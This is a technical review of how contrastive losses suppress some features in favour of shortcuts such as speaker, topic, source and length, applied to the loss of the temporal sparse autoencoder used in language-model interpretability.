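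For example, suppose fluffiness has variance 1, one kind of background 0.9, the class (dog or cat) 0.64, and a second kind of background 0.5. A code of three numbers has room only for the constant 1, fluffiness and the first background, so it loses the difference between dogs and cats, which a fourth number would preserve. In simulations, encoders trained by gradient descent lost the class once the variance of an irrelevant feature exceeded that of the class, as the theorem predicts.

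This suggests using a larger code. Xue and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after adding one random bit to each image. Widening the network, which also enlarged its code, raised class accuracy from 23.5% to 57.4%. Some of that gain may have come from the wider network rather than the larger code.

Their second theorem describes a case where the smallest-weight encoder ignores the class however large the code is. There are so many irrelevant features that almost every example has its own, and the alterations between the two members of a pair disturb the class slightly but leave the irrelevant feature intact. The borrower's name in the mortgage contract is close to being such a feature. If its trace in the activations stays steadier than the signs of the subject do, the theorem's conditions roughly hold, and a dictionary of 16,000 features would not by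 itself keep the encoder from ignoring the subject.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to an SAE. An SAE's encoder is closer to a linear model than a deep image network is, but the theory has no sparsity constraint and does not use InfoNCE. Xue and colleagues also leave open whether gradient descent converges to the smallest-weight solution for losses of this kind. *Whence the Voice?* (2026) applies their account to a system that locates sounds in video, where training on two sound sources converges on the one whose sound and image match more strongly.

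*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) had offered a different explanation, in which training gets stuck. A code with too few dimensions cannot hold all the information in an image. If the best such code is given extra dimensions, all set to zero, every dot product stays the same, and so does the loss. The gradient in the new dimensions is zero because every code is zero there, so gradient descent started exactly at this point would stay there, with a larger code that carries no more information than the small one. The best achievable loss also barely improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so leaving this point would reduce the loss very little.

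The proof's weakness is that it allows the resting point to be either a local minimum or a saddle point, and training can often escape a saddle. Proposition 1 is more pessimistic because it puts suppression at the global minimum, where the loss can't go any lower. In Li and colleagues' experiment on images of digits over photographic backgrounds, doubling the code from 512 to 1,024 numbers left digit accuracy at about 16%. We would expect this result from either their argument or Xue and colleagues' second theorem.

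### Adding a task that needs the lost feature

Li and colleagues proposed training the encoder both to match pairs and to help a decoder fill in hidden patches of the image. The combined loss is $\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda \mathcal{L}_p$, where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the error in the restored image and $\lambda$ is 10. If the encoder drops the digit, the decoder will get the digit's pixels wrong, and the resulting error pushes the encoder towards keeping it. They trained on the restoration task alone for the first 30 of 200 epochs.

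They compared several versions of the second task on the digits and backgrounds, each time training a simple classifier on the fixed codes:

| Task added to the contrastive loss | Digit accuracy | Background accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| Reordering shuffled patches | 16.1% | 47.7% |
| Reconstructing the whole image (autoencoder) | 65.6% | 42.9% |
| Filling in hidden patches, both losses from the start | 24.9% | 47.8% |
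| Filling in hidden patches, restoration first | 88.3% | 46.5% |

Training the model to reorder patches barely helped, presumably because the background alone is enough to put them in order. A second task helps only if it requires the missing feature. The order of training mattered just as much. When both losses were used from the start, the contrastive loss dominated early and the restoration task didn't recover the digit.

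Robinson and colleagues remark that this combination harms some features to avoid suppressing others. The table shows this harm, but it is small compared with the gain. Filling in patches lowered background accuracy by two points and raised digit accuracy by more than 70. On photographs of faces, it raised accuracy on gender from 78.6% to 87.2% and on age from 44.5% to 50.0%, while accuracy on ethnicity, the feature that had dominated, fell from 61.9% to 61.2%. The criticism applies more strongly to the plain autoencoder, which lowered background accuracy by nearly six points and raised digit accuracy by much less.

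That version is the most like a contrastive SAE, which already has a reconstruction loss. So there is some reason to expect an SAE to resist suppression better than the image networks in the random-bits experiment. The protection is likely to be uneven, though, because reconstruction protects a feature in proportion to the error that dropping it would cause. A digit covers many pixels, whereas a faint property of an activation may contribute very little to the squared error. The last two rows also suggest a simple experiment, which is to train an SAE on reconstruction alone, add the contrastive term later, and see whether different features survive.

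### Changing what the negatives have in common

The other approach is to stop the easy feature from being useful. In the extreme case, the example, its partner and all the negatives in each batch share the same value of some feature, although the value may change from batch to batch. Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that every encoder that minimises the limiting loss then suppresses that feature.

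To see why, suppose the feature is colour. On red batches, the loss is lowest only if the codes of red images spread evenly over the whole sphere, and the same is true for blue images on blue batches. Red and blue images therefore have the same distribution of codes, which is the definition of suppression. Like Proposition 1, this proposition assumes that the features are independent and uniform.

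Based on Hyvärinen and Morioka's results with brain recordings, it may help to take a text example's negatives from its own source, because encoding the source would then not help to identify the positive example. But drawing all the negatives from documents on the same subject would also remove the incentive to encode subject, so we have to decide which shared properties we are willing to lose.

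A gentler method is to give more weight to difficult negatives, whose codes are already similar to the example's. These tend to share whatever features the encoder currently uses. Robinson and colleagues did this both by lowering the temperature and by sampling difficult negatives more often. Their encoders represented colour well and shape and texture poorly when the negatives were easy, and the reverse when they were difficult. On the photographs with pasted digits, the easiest settings made object recognition worse than before training. A contrastive SAE's temperature may therefore affect which features it learns as well as how quickly it learns them.

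Their own remedy, implicit feature modification, tries to avoid this trade. It alters the codes during training, moving each negative a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the example and moving the true partner the same distance away. This removes some of the difference that the encoder was relying on. If $s^+$ is the partner's similarity to the example and $s_i^-$ is that of negative $i$, the altered loss is

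$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one, so the encoder has to match pairs both with and without the alteration.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\varepsilon/\tau}$ shows that the method is equivalent to counting each negative $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each negative counts about 1.5 times at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55 times at 0.05. As the number of negatives goes to infinity, this factor only adds a constant to the loss, so the same encoders are optimal with or without it. Proposition 1 therefore still applies in that limit, and any benefit must come from finite batches and the path training takes.

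The method's benefits were mostly modest. On the coloured shapes, it improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. On lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing rose from 0.566 to 0.615, while several other outcomes showed no clear change. On the pasted digits, it improved object recognition slightly without harming digit recognition. The method also gives no direct way to tell which feature it has weakened, which would be a drawback for anyone using it to remove document identity in particular.

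Difficult negatives are not always enough to make a model learn the intended feature. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) studied a model that matches audio clips to written captions and had become worse at recognising emotion in speech. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter left accuracy at 21%. A model can easily match a caption about a man yelling near ducks by the sound of the ducks, without using the emotion. Training on 7,442 clips of actors speaking twelve fixed sentences in six emotions raised accuracy to 51%, because the words no longer identified the clip.

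Tonmoy then returned to the larger set and changed only what each clip was contrasted with. Grouping clips with similar scenes into the same batch made the negatives more alike but did not improve accuracy, which was 22.2%, against 23.1% for random batches. The captions still differed in small ways that were enough to find the right match. Replacing the 25,392 distinct captions with 16 descriptions of emotional tone raised accuracy from 22.1% to 31.0%, and the results were consistent over three runs.

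The new captions are almost labels, so this experiment had more supervision than an ordinary contrastive method would. The effect was also much smaller on improvised speech, where accuracy rose from 20.4% to 22.3%. Even so, the comparison suggests that negatives from the same subject or source may not be enough for text if each document still has a small identifying detail that helps the model find its partner.

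Negatives from the same document would do that, and a study of people suggests what may happen. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained contrastive encoders on home sensor records covering up to 2.7 years. Each positive pair was two periods from the same person's record. The person therefore corresponds to a document, and their current behaviour to a variable that changes within it. They measured how much the encoders' output improved predictions of a person's next few days over predictions from that person's average behaviour alone.

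As the positive pairs were spaced further apart in time, this information declined, and at the widest spacing the trained encoder provided less than 10% as much as an untrained one. Phone recordings from a separate group of 199 people showed the same decline. Keeping the pairs close together helped, but information about current behaviour still fell as the records grew longer. The codes for distant periods became more similar even though training had never paired them. Methods that pair neighbouring tokens may have the same problem, because short distances between positives did not stop the code from becoming uniform across a long record.

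When Mahmood and colleagues used other periods from the same person as negatives, information about current behaviour returned to the level found with short records. The person's identity remained easy to decode, so the change did not cause the complete suppression described in Proposition 2, which requires every negative to share the feature. The equivalent for an SAE would be to take some negatives from elsewhere in the same document. If text behaves like these records, this would help the code keep properties that vary within a document, such as whether the current sentence is true, even if the code still identified the document.

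## Speaker, topic, source and length shortcuts in speech and text encoders

Engineers also train encoders for tasks such as speech recognition and search on pairs taken from the same recording or document. The speaker's voice, the topic, the source website or even the length of the text can be enough to match a pair. Several teams changed only the negatives and measured how this affected the property they wanted the encoder to learn.

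Unlike training an SAE, training these encoders changes the whole network and does not require the code to be sparse or to reconstruct the input. The size of an effect in speech is therefore weak evidence of its size in an SAE. The reasoning about which properties the loss rewards still applies to SAEs, because those properties depend mainly on the choice of pairs and negatives.

### Voices

Van den Oord and colleagues tested their method, contrastive predictive coding (CPC), on 100 hours of recorded speech from 251 speakers. The network computes a vector for every 10 milliseconds of sound and a summary of the vectors so far. It is trained to use this summary to pick the true vector for each of the next 12 steps from a set of candidates. After training, a linear classifier used the summaries to identify which of 41 phones (speech sounds such as "sh") the speaker was producing.

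The training windows lasted little more than a second. A voice hardly changes in that time, while the phone changes often, so the voice corresponds to a document-constant variable and the phone to one that varies within the document. The team compared five sources of negatives:

| Source of the negatives | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixed speakers | 64.6% |
| Mixed speakers, without the current recording | 57.3% |
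| Same speaker | 65.5% |
| Same speaker, without the current recording | 64.6% |
| Current recording only | 65.2% |

The only choice that did much harm was drawing negatives from mixed speakers and never from the current recording. Most of those negatives have a different voice from the true answer, so the encoder can find the answer by voice and needs the phones less.

Mixing speakers did little harm as long as some negatives came from the current recording. Each processor drew its negatives from eight recordings, so if it drew evenly, about one in eight came from the current one. That share seems to have been enough to recover nearly all the lost accuracy. With 128 candidates, for example, a code that captures only the voice can narrow the choice to about 16. Guessing among those leaves a loss of $\log 16$, more than half of the $\log 128$ for pure guessing. Encoding the phones is the obvious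 way to reduce the remaining loss.

Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, explain the effect through the score that CPC learns. For a candidate $x$ and a past $h$, the ideal score is proportional to $p(x\mid h)/q(x)$, where $q$ is the distribution that supplies the negatives. If we split $x$ into a voice $c$ and a phone $v$, the ratio becomes

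$$\frac{p(x\mid h)}{q(x)} = \frac{p(c\mid h)}{q(c)}\cdot\frac{p(v\mid c,h)}{q(v\mid c)}$$

When the negatives come from the same speaker, $q$ puts all its weight on the voice already in $h$, so the first factor equals 1 and only the phones affect the score. When they come from many speakers, the first factor is large for the right voice and close to zero for the others, so representing the voice lowers the loss.

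Their own experiment used nine negatives per example. When the model predicted two steps ahead, the phone error rate was 51.3% with negatives from the whole batch and 47.5% with negatives from the same utterance. A classifier applied directly to the sound spectrum had an error rate of 50.0%, so training with whole-batch negatives had made phones slightly harder to classify. When the model predicted further ahead, same-utterance negatives lowered the error rate by only 0.6 to 1.6 points.

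The benefit also varies with the data. *Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning* (2021) describes a related method for finding where phones and words begin. Same-utterance negatives raised its phone-boundary score from 71.96 to 80.23 on one collection of speech, but only from 86.3 to 86.73 on another.

A model that recognizes phones better can still encode the speaker. Van den Oord and colleagues identified the speaker with 97.4% accuracy, but they reported this figure for only one model, not for each choice of negatives. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) reports that CPC models trained with same-speaker negatives, by then the more common choice, still encode the speaker, in directions orthogonal to those for phones. This falls short of the complete suppression in Robinson and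 colleagues' Proposition 2, but because the directions are orthogonal, a simple projection could remove much of the speaker information and leave the phones largely intact.

Speaker identity, which a researcher studying speech sounds (phones) would call a shortcut, is what some encoders are meant to learn. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) reviews methods that take both halves of a pair from one recording and assume that every negative comes from a different person.

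### Authors and their topics

An encoder can learn writing style by treating two posts by the same person as a positive pair and posts by other people as negatives. But a person often returns to the same subjects, so the encoder can also match their posts by topic. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to remove this shortcut by choosing negatives on the same topic.

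They used posts from 100 subreddits, the topical communities of the website Reddit. Each of their 210,000 training examples consists of an anchor post, another post by the same author, and a post by someone else. The other person's post came from the anchor's own conversation, from the same subreddit, or from anywhere in the collection. The anchor and its partner stayed the same in all three versions, so only the negative differed. The team fine-tuned a pretrained language model, RoBERTa, on each version and tested how often it picked the author's post over the other one:

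| Negatives in training | Tested within a conversation | Tested within a subreddit | Tested on random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53% | 58% | 63% |
| Random posts | 59% | 65% | 77% |
| Same subreddit | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Same conversation | 68% | 69% | 70% |

The 77% is the highest score in the table but the least informative, because it could come entirely from topic. In the test on random posts, the author's two posts shared a subreddit in 55% of cases, and the other person's post shared it in only 2%. A rule that picked whichever post shared the subreddit, and guessed when both or neither did, would also be right about 77% of the time. The encoder can't have been following this rule alone, because it scored 59% within a conversation, where the rule would do worse than chance.

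A second test measured whether the encoder matched a sentence to one in the same style about something else, or to a paraphrase in a different style. The original RoBERTa matched on style only 5% of the time. Training with random negatives raised this to 24%, with subreddit negatives to 32%, and with conversation negatives to 42%. That is still below the 50% expected by chance, although the test is hard because the paraphrase shares many of the sentence's words. Much of the gain was in formality, where accuracy rose from 50% with random negatives to 69% with conversation negatives. Accuracy on spellings such as "nb3r" stayed below 10% throughout.

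Wegmann and colleagues also used their best encoder to cluster posts, to see what it had learned. One cluster contained posts with no final punctuation mark, and another contained posts with line breaks. In a third, 90% of the posts used a curly apostrophe, which was almost absent elsewhere. An author may use curly apostrophes consistently only because of their keyboard or app. When topic no longer separated the posts, the encoder relied on other stable traits, not all of which most people would call style.

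### Sentence length

Length can be a shortcut even when both halves of a pair are the same sentence. SimCSE, a popular method for sentence embeddings (vectors meant to capture a sentence's meaning), passes each sentence through the network twice. Random dropout, which switches off some of the network's units, makes the two embeddings differ slightly. Both copies have the same length, while the negatives (other sentences) usually have different lengths, and the network receives every token's position. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) therefore suspected in *ESimCSE* that SimCSE would rate sentences of similar length as too similar in meaning.

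They compared the model's similarity scores with human ratings on seven datasets. The model's scores exceeded the ratings by 18.18 points on average when the sentences' lengths differed by three or less, and by 16.34 when they differed by more, a gap of 1.84. To reduce this gap, they repeated a few words in one copy of each sentence, so that "I like this apple" might become "I like like this apple". This reduced the average gap to 0.71 and made the scores agree better with human ratings.

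The averages hide how much the bias varies between datasets. The original gap was more than seven points on two datasets and nearly five points in the opposite direction on another. After word repetition, the gap had reversed on four of the seven datasets, and its average absolute size had hardly changed. Word repetition did shift the scores in the intended direction on six datasets, so it probably weakened the shortcut. But some of the gap may come from the sentences in each dataset, so it is hard to say how much of the bias remains.

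The team also tried changing the negatives by filling each batch with sentences of similar length. Agreement with human ratings on a development set was 82.45 for SimCSE, 84.09 with word repetition, and between 81.92 and 83.00 with the length-matched batches. Wu, Gao and colleagues suggest that these batches helped little because they allowed too few comparisons. Another likely reason is that the sentences in each batch were barely matched for length. Even the finest division put every sentence of eight or more words into one group, and most sentences in the Wikipedia training text are probably that long. So the experiment doesn't show that properly matched negatives would fail.

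### Sources and single-source batches

Search systems use text embeddings to find documents close in meaning to a query. Some embedding models are trained on pairs similar to those used for a temporal SAE. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) uses neighbouring pieces of Internet text as positive pairs, and *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), which introduced the search encoder Contriever, takes both texts in each positive pair from the same document.

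Other models train on many collections at once, such as forum questions paired with their answers and scientific paper titles paired with abstracts. In a mixed batch, the answer to a forum question may be the only text that looks like a forum post, so the model could match the two by source alone. *Nomic Embed* (Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues, 2024) fills each batch of 16,384 pairs from just one of its 29 datasets to discourage the model from learning "source-specific shortcuts".

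Merrick, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Arctic-Embed*, measured the effect of drawing each batch from a single source. With the same starting model, data and batch size, single-source batches scored 46.97 on a standard set of search tasks and mixed batches scored 43.74. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are ranked nearer the top. Single-source batches a quarter of the size, with 4,096 pairs, still scored 45.36. On one dataset tracked during training, the model with mixed batches improved quickly and then levelled off, as we would expect if it learned an easy shortcut early and gained little afterwards.

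Single-source batches might also help because mixed batches contain too many easy negatives. Merrick (2024), in *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining*, went further by dividing a single source into ten topic clusters and filling each batch from one cluster. The training loss rose substantially, so the negatives had become harder. Merrick favours this explanation for the benefit of single-source batches too, but admits that the evidence isn't conclusive. It is hard to separate from the source-shortcut explanation, because a negative from the same source is harder precisely when the encoder has been using source. Search scores can't distinguish the two, since they don't measure how much source information is left in the code.

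### The shortcuts in newer models

Newer embedding models still encode source information. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on documents that describe the same thing but come from different sources or are in different languages. The researchers applied linear erasure, which makes the smallest linear change to the vectors that stops any linear classifier from recovering a given label. If source distorts the distances between documents, erasing it should make matching documents easier to find.

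The erasure improved matching for all ten models. Given a summary of a US Supreme Court case from Wikipedia or the legal database LexisNexis, Nomic-v2, a successor to Nomic Embed, ranked the other source's summary of the same case first 25% of the time before the erasure and 38% after. On Swiss court summaries in German and Italian, erasing the language raised Nomic-v2's score from 60% to 77% and that of the smaller model E5-small from 3% to 54%.

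Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, found that a linear probe on E5-small's embeddings identified the source or language almost perfectly on six collections, with scores of at least 0.999, where 0.5 is chance. On two collections of Swiss legal texts in three languages, groups that an algorithm found in the embeddings without any labels worked as well for erasure as the true language labels, so the most obvious groups in the data were evidently the languages.

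Linear erasure doesn't remove all the information about a property. After Kiepura and colleagues used the true labels to erase language from the codes of the Swiss court summaries, the linear probe's score fell to 0.577, but a small nonlinear network still scored 0.923. Even so, the share of summaries whose counterpart appeared in the first ten search results rose from 49% to 97%. A property can therefore remain in a code without much harming the comparisons that people want to make.

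These findings don't show that the contrastive loss introduced the source information. The models start from pretrained language models, which presumably already represent language and format. Fan and colleagues argue that such signals persist because they help with the training objective, but their experiments test finished models and don't compare training methods.

The evidence on length and wording is more mixed. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and measured which one a search encoder preferred, using 250 questions per comparison. The encoders favoured short documents, information near the beginning, repeated names and exact word matches. The preference for short documents differs from SimCSE's length effect, which concerns texts of equal length. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) examines whether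 rewriting the query reduces the same four biases.

For questions such as "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", Fayyaz and colleagues compared a passage that opened by naming Leonessa and its sister city with one that opened with another sentence about Leonessa. Contriever, which is trained to match segments of the same document against negatives from other texts, tended to prefer the passage without the answer. The best encoders trained on labelled questions clearly preferred the passage with the answer. The researchers attribute Contriever's preference to its training. The name "Leonessa" probably occurs throughout an article about the town and in few others, so it is enough to match the segments, whereas the sister city may appear only once. Like the borrower's name in the mortgage contract, the town's name identifies the document but not what any particular sentence claims.

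### The costs of different negatives

Changing the negatives made phones easier to decode, gave style more weight relative to topic, and improved search. The researchers who studied phones measured no loss from the change. Wegmann and colleagues did find a loss on a style test in which content gave no help, where the original RoBERTa scored 80% and the fine-tuned encoders scored between 71% and 73%. But the drop was about the same for every choice of negatives, so it came from training on authorship rather than from the control for topic. The control also requires conversation labels, which most text collections lack.

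Topic clusters affected search less evenly. Merrick's average score over 15 datasets rose from 39.23 to 39.50, but the score on a dataset of scientific claims fell from 57.70 to 55.75. Scores also fell on two other datasets, one of climate claims and one of scientific papers. The theory suggests this kind of tradeoff when all the negatives share a topic.

Fan and colleagues suggest that single-source batches may also leave different sources in separate regions of the embedding space. Suppose we rotated the codes of all forum posts and left the codes of all scientific abstracts alone. Similarities within each source would stay the same, so if no batch mixed the two sources, the loss would not change. Yet a forum post and an abstract about the same disease could end up far apart. In practice one network encodes both sources, which probably keeps them roughly aligned.

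An SAE could do the equivalent of this rotation by using one feature for a disease in forum posts and another for the same disease in abstracts. The reconstruction term would discourage this if the language model represents the disease along the same direction in both, but the contrastive term would not. A researcher who wants concepts that recur across sources therefore needs some negatives from other sources as well. In the CPC results, negatives from many speakers did little harm as long as some came from the current recording, which suggests that a mixture can work.

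Erasure after training avoids these choices, but it needs a label for whatever it removes and enough documents per label. Fan and colleagues tried to erase the source from English news articles, but search did not improve. The articles came from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles each. Document identity is the extreme case, with exactly one document per label.

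## The temporal sparse autoencoder and what its loss rewards

The temporal sparse autoencoder (T-SAE) uses pairs much like those of the speech and search encoders, with neighbouring tokens as positives and tokens from elsewhere in the corpus as negatives. Bhalla and colleagues added this contrastive term to an SAE because they were dissatisfied with the features ordinary SAEs find.

### Why the T-SAE compares neighbouring tokens

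Many SAE features respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Bhalla and colleagues list more than 50 features in one public SAE that fire on the word "the". They think this is more likely a flaw in SAEs than a sign that language models represent little beyond such surface patterns. SAEs treat every token as a separate example, although the meaning of a passage extends across many words. In their example sentence, "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy," a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should fire only on "plants".

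An ordinary SAE's loss does not specifically reward keeping the plant biology feature on from one token to the next. The feature uses part of the sparsity budget at every token where it is on, and at some tokens another feature will reduce the error more. So the plant biology feature may switch on and off while the subject of the passage stays the same.

The remedy starts from a model of how people produce text. A speaker chooses each token using the text so far, some high-level variables $\mathbf{h}_t$ and some low-level variables $\mathbf{l}_t$. The language model then represents these variables in an activation $\mathbf{x}_t = g(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{l}_t)$, where $g$ is invertible. Bhalla and colleagues make two assumptions. Temporal consistency means that $\mathbf{h}_t \approx \mathbf{h}_{t'}$ for any two tokens in the same sequence. Hierarchy means that the high-level variables come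 close to determining the activation without help:

$$\|g(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{0}) - \mathbf{x}_t\| \le \epsilon$$

The low-level variables supply whatever is missing.

The first assumption defines high-level variables by how long they last. A document's subject qualifies, but so do its language, its format and its author's style. A feature for one website's house style would also count as high-level, even though the paper usually describes high-level features as semantic.

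### Two groups of features

The T-SAE puts 20% of its 16,000 or so features into a high-level group and the other 80% into a low-level group. Luo and colleagues object that this decides in advance which features will carry lasting information, so the experimenter's expectations shape what the SAE learns. The design resembles a Matryoshka SAE with two nested dictionaries. Let $h$ be the size of the high-level group. Training measures two reconstruction errors:

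$$\mathcal{L}_H = \big\|\mathbf{x}_t - (\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{0:h}\,\mathbf{f}_{0:h}(\mathbf{x}_t) + \mathbf{b})\big\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_L = \big\|\mathbf{x}_t - (\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}_t) + \mathbf{b})\big\|^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_H$ is the reconstruction error using only the high-level features, and $\mathcal{L}_L$ is the error using all the features. The low-level group therefore learns to reconstruct what the high-level group misses.

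In the earlier toy dictionary, reconstructing "leaves" favoured putting the plant feature in the inner group rather than the plural feature. Consistency favours the same choice, because the plant feature stays on at the next token while the plural feature switches off. Reconstruction and consistency would conflict if the lasting property were weak and the brief one strong.

The contrastive term applies only to the high-level code $\mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{f}_{0:h}(\mathbf{x}_t)$. For a batch of $N$ pairs it is

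$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}} + \log\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}} - 2\,s_{ii}\Big)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the code of the later token in pair $i$ and the code of the earlier token in pair $j$. This is InfoNCE in both directions, with the logarithm of each fraction written as a difference. In one direction, each token has to pick out its predecessor from the $N$ predecessors in the batch. In the other, each predecessor has to pick out the token that followed it. The full loss adds $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$ to the reconstruction errors, with $\alpha = 1$ in the main experiments. The Matryoshka SAE that Bhalla and colleagues use for comparison has the same 20/80 split, so it is roughly a T-SAE with $\alpha = 0$.

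The negatives stop the high-level features from matching every pair by staying the same everywhere, a failure that Bhalla and colleagues call "smoothness collapse". *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which applies T-SAEs to reasoning models, gives the same reason for using them. Random negatives from a large corpus prevent collapse well enough, but they don't favour features that encode subject over features that encode format.

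It is unclear how much weight the contrastive term has in the total loss. As printed, the formula sums the reconstruction errors over the batch but averages the contrastive term, so doubling the batch would halve the contrastive term's relative weight. An implementation may well average both, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Token Scale* when they rebuilt the T-SAE as a baseline for a different kind of SAE. The weight seems to matter, since Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) report in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that the weight of their own contrastive loss controls a trade-off in SAEs trained on video.

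### What separates a pair from its negatives

Bhalla and colleagues load activations as adjacent pairs and then shuffle the pairs, so each batch mixes text from many documents. If the shuffling covers $D$ documents of equal length, any given negative comes from the same document as the example with probability $1/D$. With a million documents and a batch of 2,048 pairs, there are 2.1 million ways to match one pair with another, and we would expect about two of these matches to share a document. Most batches would contain at least one such match, but only about one pair in 500 would have a negative from its own document.

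Training code often shuffles within a smaller buffer. A buffer of 10,000 documents would give about 210 matches per batch, or one same-document negative for every five pairs. Unequal document lengths raise these numbers, since a book contributes many more pairs than a forum post. Even so, nearly all the negatives would come from other documents.

Any property that stays the same from one token to the next but usually differs between documents therefore helps the T-SAE match its pairs. These properties include subject, source, language, format and author.

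The loss also rewards features that track position in the text, although position is not constant across a document. Adjacent tokens, such as 400 and 401, have almost the same position, while most negatives come from earlier or later in their own documents. Lubana and colleagues found that activations change systematically with position, so a T-SAE could learn such features.

### How much each kind of code gains

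The following numbers are a calculation from the published formula, not an experiment. The formula Bhalla and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, has no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. If their released code divides the similarities by a temperature below 1, the results below for a temperature of 0.1 may be a better guide.

SAE strengths are never negative, so the cosine similarities between codes lie between 0 and 1. Making the codes larger doesn't widen this range, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length.

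Suppose a batch has 2,048 pairs, all from different documents, and a code is identical for the two tokens of each pair. For each example, the code also matches $m$ of the negatives exactly and shares no feature with the rest. The loss in one direction is then

$$\ell(m) = \log\Big((1+m)\,e^{1/\tau} + (N-1-m)\Big) - \frac{1}{\tau}$$

A code that is the same for every token matches all 2,047 negatives, which gives a loss of 7.625 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A code that separates every document matches no negatives, which gives a loss of 6.625. If a code records only which of 100 equally common subjects a text has, it matches about 20 negatives, and the loss is 6.642. This subject-only code achieves 98% of the possible reduction in loss without distinguishing between documents on the same subject.

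| What the code records | Loss at temperature 1 | Share of possible reduction | Loss at temperature 0.1 | Share of possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.625 | 0% | 7.625 | 0% |
| One of 10 formats | 6.784 | 84% | 5.327 | 30% |
| One of 100 subjects | 6.642 | 98% | 3.071 | 60% |
| The exact document | 6.625 | 100% | 0.089 | 100% |

The published loss adds the two directions, which doubles the losses and leaves the percentages unchanged.

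At a temperature of 1, once the features identify a document's subject, learning to identify the document itself lowers the loss by only a further 0.017 nats. This weakens the worry that the loss drives the T-SAE's features towards identifying individual documents.

But the same calculation applies to any variable with 100 equally common values. A code that records which of 100 websites a text came from would also score 6.642, and adding subject to it would lower the loss by at most 0.017 nats. Even a code that records only which of ten document formats a text has would achieve 84% of the possible reduction. The contrastive term therefore does little to favour subject over source, or to reward adding one to a code that already records the other. Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 1 is a similar result for an idealised loss with unlimited negatives.

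Larger batches would make little difference, because at a temperature of 1 the best possible reduction in the loss is almost exactly one nat whether the batch has 256 pairs or 2,048. In the earlier example with 256 candidates, batch size mattered because the temperature was low enough for a perfect code to bring the loss close to zero.

An approximation from Bhalla and colleagues' appendix makes the published loss easier to interpret. When similarities are small, $e^s$ is close to $1+s$, so the loss is nearly linear in the similarities. They suggest the linear version as a possible replacement that might suit SAE codes better and train faster. If $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the high-level code rescaled to length 1, we can write it, up to a constant, as

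$$\ell \approx -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{u}_{t-1}\big] + \sum_k \big(\mathbb{E}[u_k]\big)^2$$

where $u_k$ is the rescaled strength of feature $k$. The first term rewards codes that stay the same from one token to the next. The second is the average similarity of two random tokens, and it penalises features that are strong across much of the corpus. A feature that is the only active one on 1% of tokens adds 0.0001, so 100 subject features add 0.01 in total. (The exact formula gives 0.017 because the linear version underestimates $e^s$ when the similarity is 1.)

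The loss favours features that persist within a passage but are rare across the corpus. A feature for English text persists very well, but it would incur a large penalty in a mostly English corpus. A feature for botany would incur a small penalty, and so would one for the layout of a particular gardening website.

The loss strongly rewards document identity only at low temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the hardest possible negative, with similarity 1, gets 2.7 times the weight of the easiest, with similarity 0. At 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. Suppose the code already records the subject perfectly. At a temperature of 1, about 2.7% of the push against the negatives falls on documents with the same subject as the example. At 0.1, the figure is 99.6%, so almost all further training pressure goes into telling apart documents on the same subject.

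### What reconstruction protects

The best defence of the T-SAE is that the contrastive term is only one part of its loss. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the low-level group, which has no temporal constraint, naturally picks up the information that the high-level group misses. Even if the high-level group represented only format, the low-level group could still represent subject, grammar and the current claim, and $\mathcal{L}_L$ would reward it for doing so.

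The high-level group also has to reconstruct activations on its own. If its code never changed within a document, its best reconstruction would be the document's average activation at every token. $\mathcal{L}_H$ would then include all the variation around that average, so the loss also rewards encoding differences between tokens. Bhalla and colleagues found that part of speech was about equally easy to predict from both groups, and they attribute this to the nested design.

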